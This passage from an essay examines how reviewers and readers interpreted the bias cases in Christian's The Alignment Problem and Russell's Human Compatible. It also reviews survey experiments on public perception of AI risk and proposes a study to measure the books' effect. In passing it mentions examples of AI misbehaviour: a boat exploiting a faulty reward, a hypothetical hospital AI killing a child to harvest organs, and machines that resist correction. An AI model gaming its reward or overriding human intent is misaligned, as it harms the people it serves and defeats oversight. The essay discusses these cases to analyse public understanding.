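Authors who want to convince lay readers that machines can act against their makers' wishes therefore no longer have to rely on a risk score that adds up a defendant's age and record. But the July attack is a poor substitute for COMPAS in one respect. Presumably neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted it, so readers can't learn from it what to do when the people who run a system are happy with it and the people it judges are not.

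## What readers and reviewers took from the cases

It is hard to find out what readers learned from COMPAS and the other bias cases because most of the evidence comes from reviews of *The Alignment Problem*, and people who publish reviews are not typical readers. Many of them work with machine learning or already write about AI risk. A reviewer with 700 words may also leave out a distinction that she understood. Reviews are therefore better evidence of which explanations reviewers passed on than of what they understood.

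### Reviewers who blamed the data

Reviewers gave cruder explanations of the Google Photos labels than of any other case. One machine-learning practitioner, writing on a forum for alignment researchers, blamed the error on a training set with very few black people in it and thought the good solution was to add more. A commenter replied that the mistake was so offensive because of a history that the photographs don't contain. His suggestion, which is close to Russell's remedy, was to allow the ape labels only when the network detected almost no sign of a person.

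The practitioner did not distort the book, since Christian's own explanation of the case relies on Hardt's point about minorities. He also said that more data would not solve many of the more serious problems. Another reviewer, a recent economics graduate, oversimplified the point by writing that the training data contained no pictures of non-white people, whereas Hardt says only that there is proportionately less data about minorities.

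The Kirkus reviewer blamed human bias for several problems that have different causes. The reviewer quoted Alciné's remark that the algorithm did what it was designed to do, added that it was "returning human biases", and applied the same explanation to sentencing tools and the colour calibration of screens. A network that has seen too few dark-skinned people can make the gorilla error even if nobody who built it was prejudiced. Christian discusses scarce data, a biased world and arrest records on different pages, so it was the reviewer who merged them. The reviewer also gave the word analogy in the wrong order, as man − doctor + woman. With the invented vectors used earlier, that comes to (−7, 3), far from "nurse" at about (9, 1). Evidently people can understand the point of the example without following the arithmetic.

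Grabb, a psychiatrist, moved from Hardt's point to models that "perpetuate bias". Scarce data makes predictions about a group less accurate, but it doesn't by itself make a model reproduce anyone's prejudice. He also wrote that sentencing algorithms had perpetuated biases "instead of accurately assigning parole". Christian's account of COMPAS is less simple. He accepts that the tool was equally accurate for black and white defendants, but objects that it made different kinds of mistakes for the two groups.

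When Christian appeared on a podcast run by the chip maker NVIDIA, the company's summary simplified the book further. It gave two examples of causes of the alignment problem, "data bias" and datasets used incorrectly or out of context. It didn't mention objectives, although Christian introduces the problem with a warning about getting precisely what we asked for. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that alignment means cleaning up data.

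Other reviews and endorsements did not explain what caused the bias. Publishers Weekly singled out face recognition that is "wildly inaccurate" for one race or gender but not another. The endorsements on Christian's page, including one from Russell, praise the book without discussing any of the cases.

### Reviewers who blamed the objective

In the Wall Street Journal, the physician Shaywitz (2020) began *‘The Alignment Problem’ Review* with the pneumonia program. It made the wrong recommendation, he wrote, while doing exactly what its programmers had told it to do. He saw this gap between intention and result as the essence of the alignment problem, and borrowed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's contrast between the purpose put into a machine and the purpose people really want.

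Shaywitz described the computer as trying to optimise survival, but the program only predicted who would die. If it had been choosing treatments to keep people alive, its score would have dropped as soon as the asthmatics it sent home began to die.

Shaywitz then offered the Google labels as "another misalignment example" and blamed deficiencies in the data set. He did not mention that this was a different kind of fault from the one he had just called the essence of the problem, an inconsistency he repeated from the book. His only comment on the parole software was to ask whether the fault was the algorithm's "or ours".

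The National CIO Review, a trade publication, stayed closer to the definition, writing in a notice that systems may meet their objectives and still reinforce bias. This is true of a résumé screener that copies past recruiters, but not of the gender classifiers.

Russell's readers had less reason to think about data. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter for alignment researchers, summarised *Human Compatible* when it came out and used the social-media feed as his example of existing harm. He listed surveillance, autonomous weapons, blackmail and fake news as problems that could arise even with AI that obeys its owner, but not discrimination. The omission may reflect his audience, since he was writing for people who already knew the field and said that he had skipped large parts of the book. He also thought the book gave the impression that AI safety only requires the right objective, at least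 with one person and one machine, and he named robustness and transparency among the problems this leaves out.

A year later, in a review of Christian's book, Shah listed the gorilla labels, COMPAS and the boat with the faulty reward together as problems with current machine learning. Christian presents them in much the same way. The problems have different causes, as an expert like Shah knows, but a newcomer who reads such a list may not realize this.

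### Disputed values and institutions

Readers got more from the COMPAS case. One blogger, initially sceptical of the book's attention to present-day AI, wrote that turning fairness into precise criteria reveals that people have conflicting intuitions about what is fair. Tufte, in a personal review, called the impossibility result one of the book's more underrated points. He wrote that the obvious complaint, that algorithms encode bias, also applies to people, and that the deeper problem is that "we haven’t done the prior philosophical work".

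The practitioner who had wanted more photographs of black people also understood this conflict and explained it with marijuana arrests. Black and white Americans report using the drug about equally, but police arrest black users much more often. Suppose police arrest 8 in every 100 black users and 2 in every 100 white users, and every arrest leads to a month in jail. Black users would then serve four times as much time, on average, for the same behaviour. A court could even this out by giving white users four months. But two people arrested for the same thing would then get different sentences because of their race, and more data wouldn't settle which approach is fair.

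On Goodreads, 86 per cent of about 5,350 ratings gave *The Alignment Problem* four or five stars. Most of the first 30 reviews displayed, out of 618, don't explain any of the bias cases and instead discuss the psychology of reward, the video games or the book's length. One reviewer correctly explained that COMPAS predicts arrest rather than crime, and that heavier policing of black people distorts the result. But the same reviewer introduced the subject as bias "due to small training datasets", and the problem with arrest records is not their size.

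The difference between the two cases is probably due in part to how Christian presents them. He gives the COMPAS dispute most of a chapter and sets out both sides, while he traces the Google Photos case to one cause. One commenter on the forum recalled making notes on arguments for COMPAS that they thought Christian had left out, then finding them a few pages later.

A few readers looked for the fault in institutions. Benjamin Zeskind, an American military lawyer, applied the book to autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), although Christian barely mentions such weapons. He started from another of Hardt's remarks, that a trained model's predictions rest on the assumption that the future looks like the past. He argued that a war in the South China Sea would not look like the war in Ukraine, so a weapon trained on data from Ukraine would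 predict poorly there, even with more of that data.

Zeskind also asked who would correct a weapon during training, since officers might disagree about what counts as an error. He took Christian's picture of developers turning knobs rather literally, as software makes those adjustments automatically. But someone still has to define the errors, and he was right that most discussion of human control concerns when a person should step in rather than who that person should be.

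Others thought Christian had paid too little attention to power. Reboot's *New Event*, a newsletter announcing one of his talks, suggested building on his analysis with an essay by Rediet Abebe and Maximilian Kasy that calls for a "power-based, not fairness-based analysis". A reader on Goodreads listed the conflict between individual and institutional values among the book's blind spots, and mentioned that Google had dismissed leading members of its AI ethics team. In *Nature*, Virginia Dignum compared the book with *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford's 2021 study of the labour, minerals and political power behind AI. Christian writes about companies whose interests conflict with their users', but devotes far more of the book to methods than to who controls them.

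### From biased software to larger risks

Popular writers hoped that familiar failures would lead readers to take unfamiliar ones seriously. The sceptical blogger thought Christian had achieved this by nudging readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are a small visible part of something much bigger. A Goodreads reviewer praised Christian for "seamlessly linking" near-term and far-term safety, and was glad he left out the usual thought experiments about superintelligence.

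Both readers were already worried about advanced AI when they opened the book. Their guess about how the book would affect other people may be right, but it isn't evidence that anybody changed their mind.

Some readers drew nearly the opposite lesson. One wrote that the book made her question whether the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass people, would happen at all, because computers need so much data and still get so much wrong. Another enjoyed the book but compared computer intelligence to a stick on the ground, which is like a forest only in being a tiny part of one. These are natural reactions to stories about software making stupid mistakes, since readers who learn that a program can't tell a man from an ape may worry less that software will outwit them. The boat and bicycle examples are less likely to have this effect, because those programs found something their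 designers had missed.

One five-star reviewer was alarmed, and wrote in capital letters that nobody knows how to align AI with human values. He mentioned a racist parole algorithm but focused on a hospital AI that might kill a healthy child to harvest the organs. That example is about a machine pursuing a goal too literally and has little to do with bias.

Two others felt that the book wasn't really about alignment. One felt "a bit cheated" by the title and called the book a machine-learning omnibus, and the other wanted a book that addressed the alignment problem directly. Jessica Dai, who apparently later wrote *The Artificiality of Alignment*, described the book's subject as "responsible AI". She had always found it hard to see what academic work on the values of systems trained by trial and reward meant in practice, whereas fairness research concerned systems that were already affecting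 people. She therefore found the bias cases more concrete, and thought the rest of alignment still needed to be connected to them.

### Experiments on public perception

None of these reviews can show that a book changed its readers' views, because nobody recorded those views beforehand. Experiments can provide better evidence, but the best-known one on AI risk tests a different question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined Crawford's 2016 complaint that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that is already happening.

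Three online experiments took place in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across topics.

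The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
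|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.005) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.005) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe but didn't consistently make them care less about present harms. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction theory. It very narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third study didn't repeat it. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is a fair summary, though the paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim.

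Some people have since treated the matter as closed. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals, but notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey of the public can't show, for example, how a government divides its research budget.

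The popular books work in the other direction, from present harms to future ones. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on how reading about existential risks affects concern about present harms, but their public data include a group that read only about immediate harms. If that group rated existential risks higher than the control group did, it would suggest that reading about present harms makes people more worried about future ones. Even so, reading a few headlines about bias is very different from reading Christian's explanation of what caused it.

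*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages closer to the books' strategy on 1,063 people. It reports that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers wanted to mobilise the public, and some work for organisations that want stronger governance of AI. Concern is also a poor measure of understanding, since a message can alarm people while giving them the wrong explanation.

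*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the nearest thing to a study of a book's effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares had co-written. Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

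The event had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an author for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him. The attendees had also chosen to come, and their initial estimates were far higher than those of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, where the median was 5 per cent. The event was about superintelligence, not risk scores, so it can't show whether bias cases persuade anyone.

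Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. These are small numbers, but if books work in a similar way, expert reviewers' reactions are a poor guide to how the books affect other readers.

### How to measure the books' effect

No published study appears to have measured how *The Alignment Problem* or *Human Compatible* affected readers' understanding. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by recruiting people who had read neither book and randomly giving each of them one of four short accounts of the Google Photos incident. The first would give missing photographs as the cause, the second would give equal penalties for all errors, the third would include both explanations and add that outsiders don't know which is right,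 and the fourth would give no cause.

Participants would then suggest remedies for invented cases whose causes the researchers had chosen. In one, a speech program makes mistakes because it was trained on very few Scottish voices, so more recordings would help. In another, a program that marks essays was trained on the marks of a teacher who scored boys higher for the same work, so adding more of her marks would only reinforce the bias. If people who had read about missing photographs recommended more data in both cases, the explanation would have oversimplified the subject for them. It would have helped if they distinguished the cases better than people who had read no explanation.

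If half of one group get the essay case right, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all, to detect a rise to 60 per cent in another group by the usual standards. With 89 people divided between two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more.

The researchers could also describe the incident as an "alignment failure" to half of each group and as a software fault to the other half. They could then ask everyone how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and why. The reasons matter as much as the estimates, because someone may become more worried after reading about a humiliating error without learning anything about why a machine might resist correction.

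The researchers would have to repeat the questions a month later to see what people remembered. Since a few paragraphs can't stand in for a whole book, they could also ask a smaller group to read all of *The Alignment Problem*. Many would probably give up partway through its 496 pages, and those who stopped early would have read mostly about bias, which Christian covers in the early chapters.
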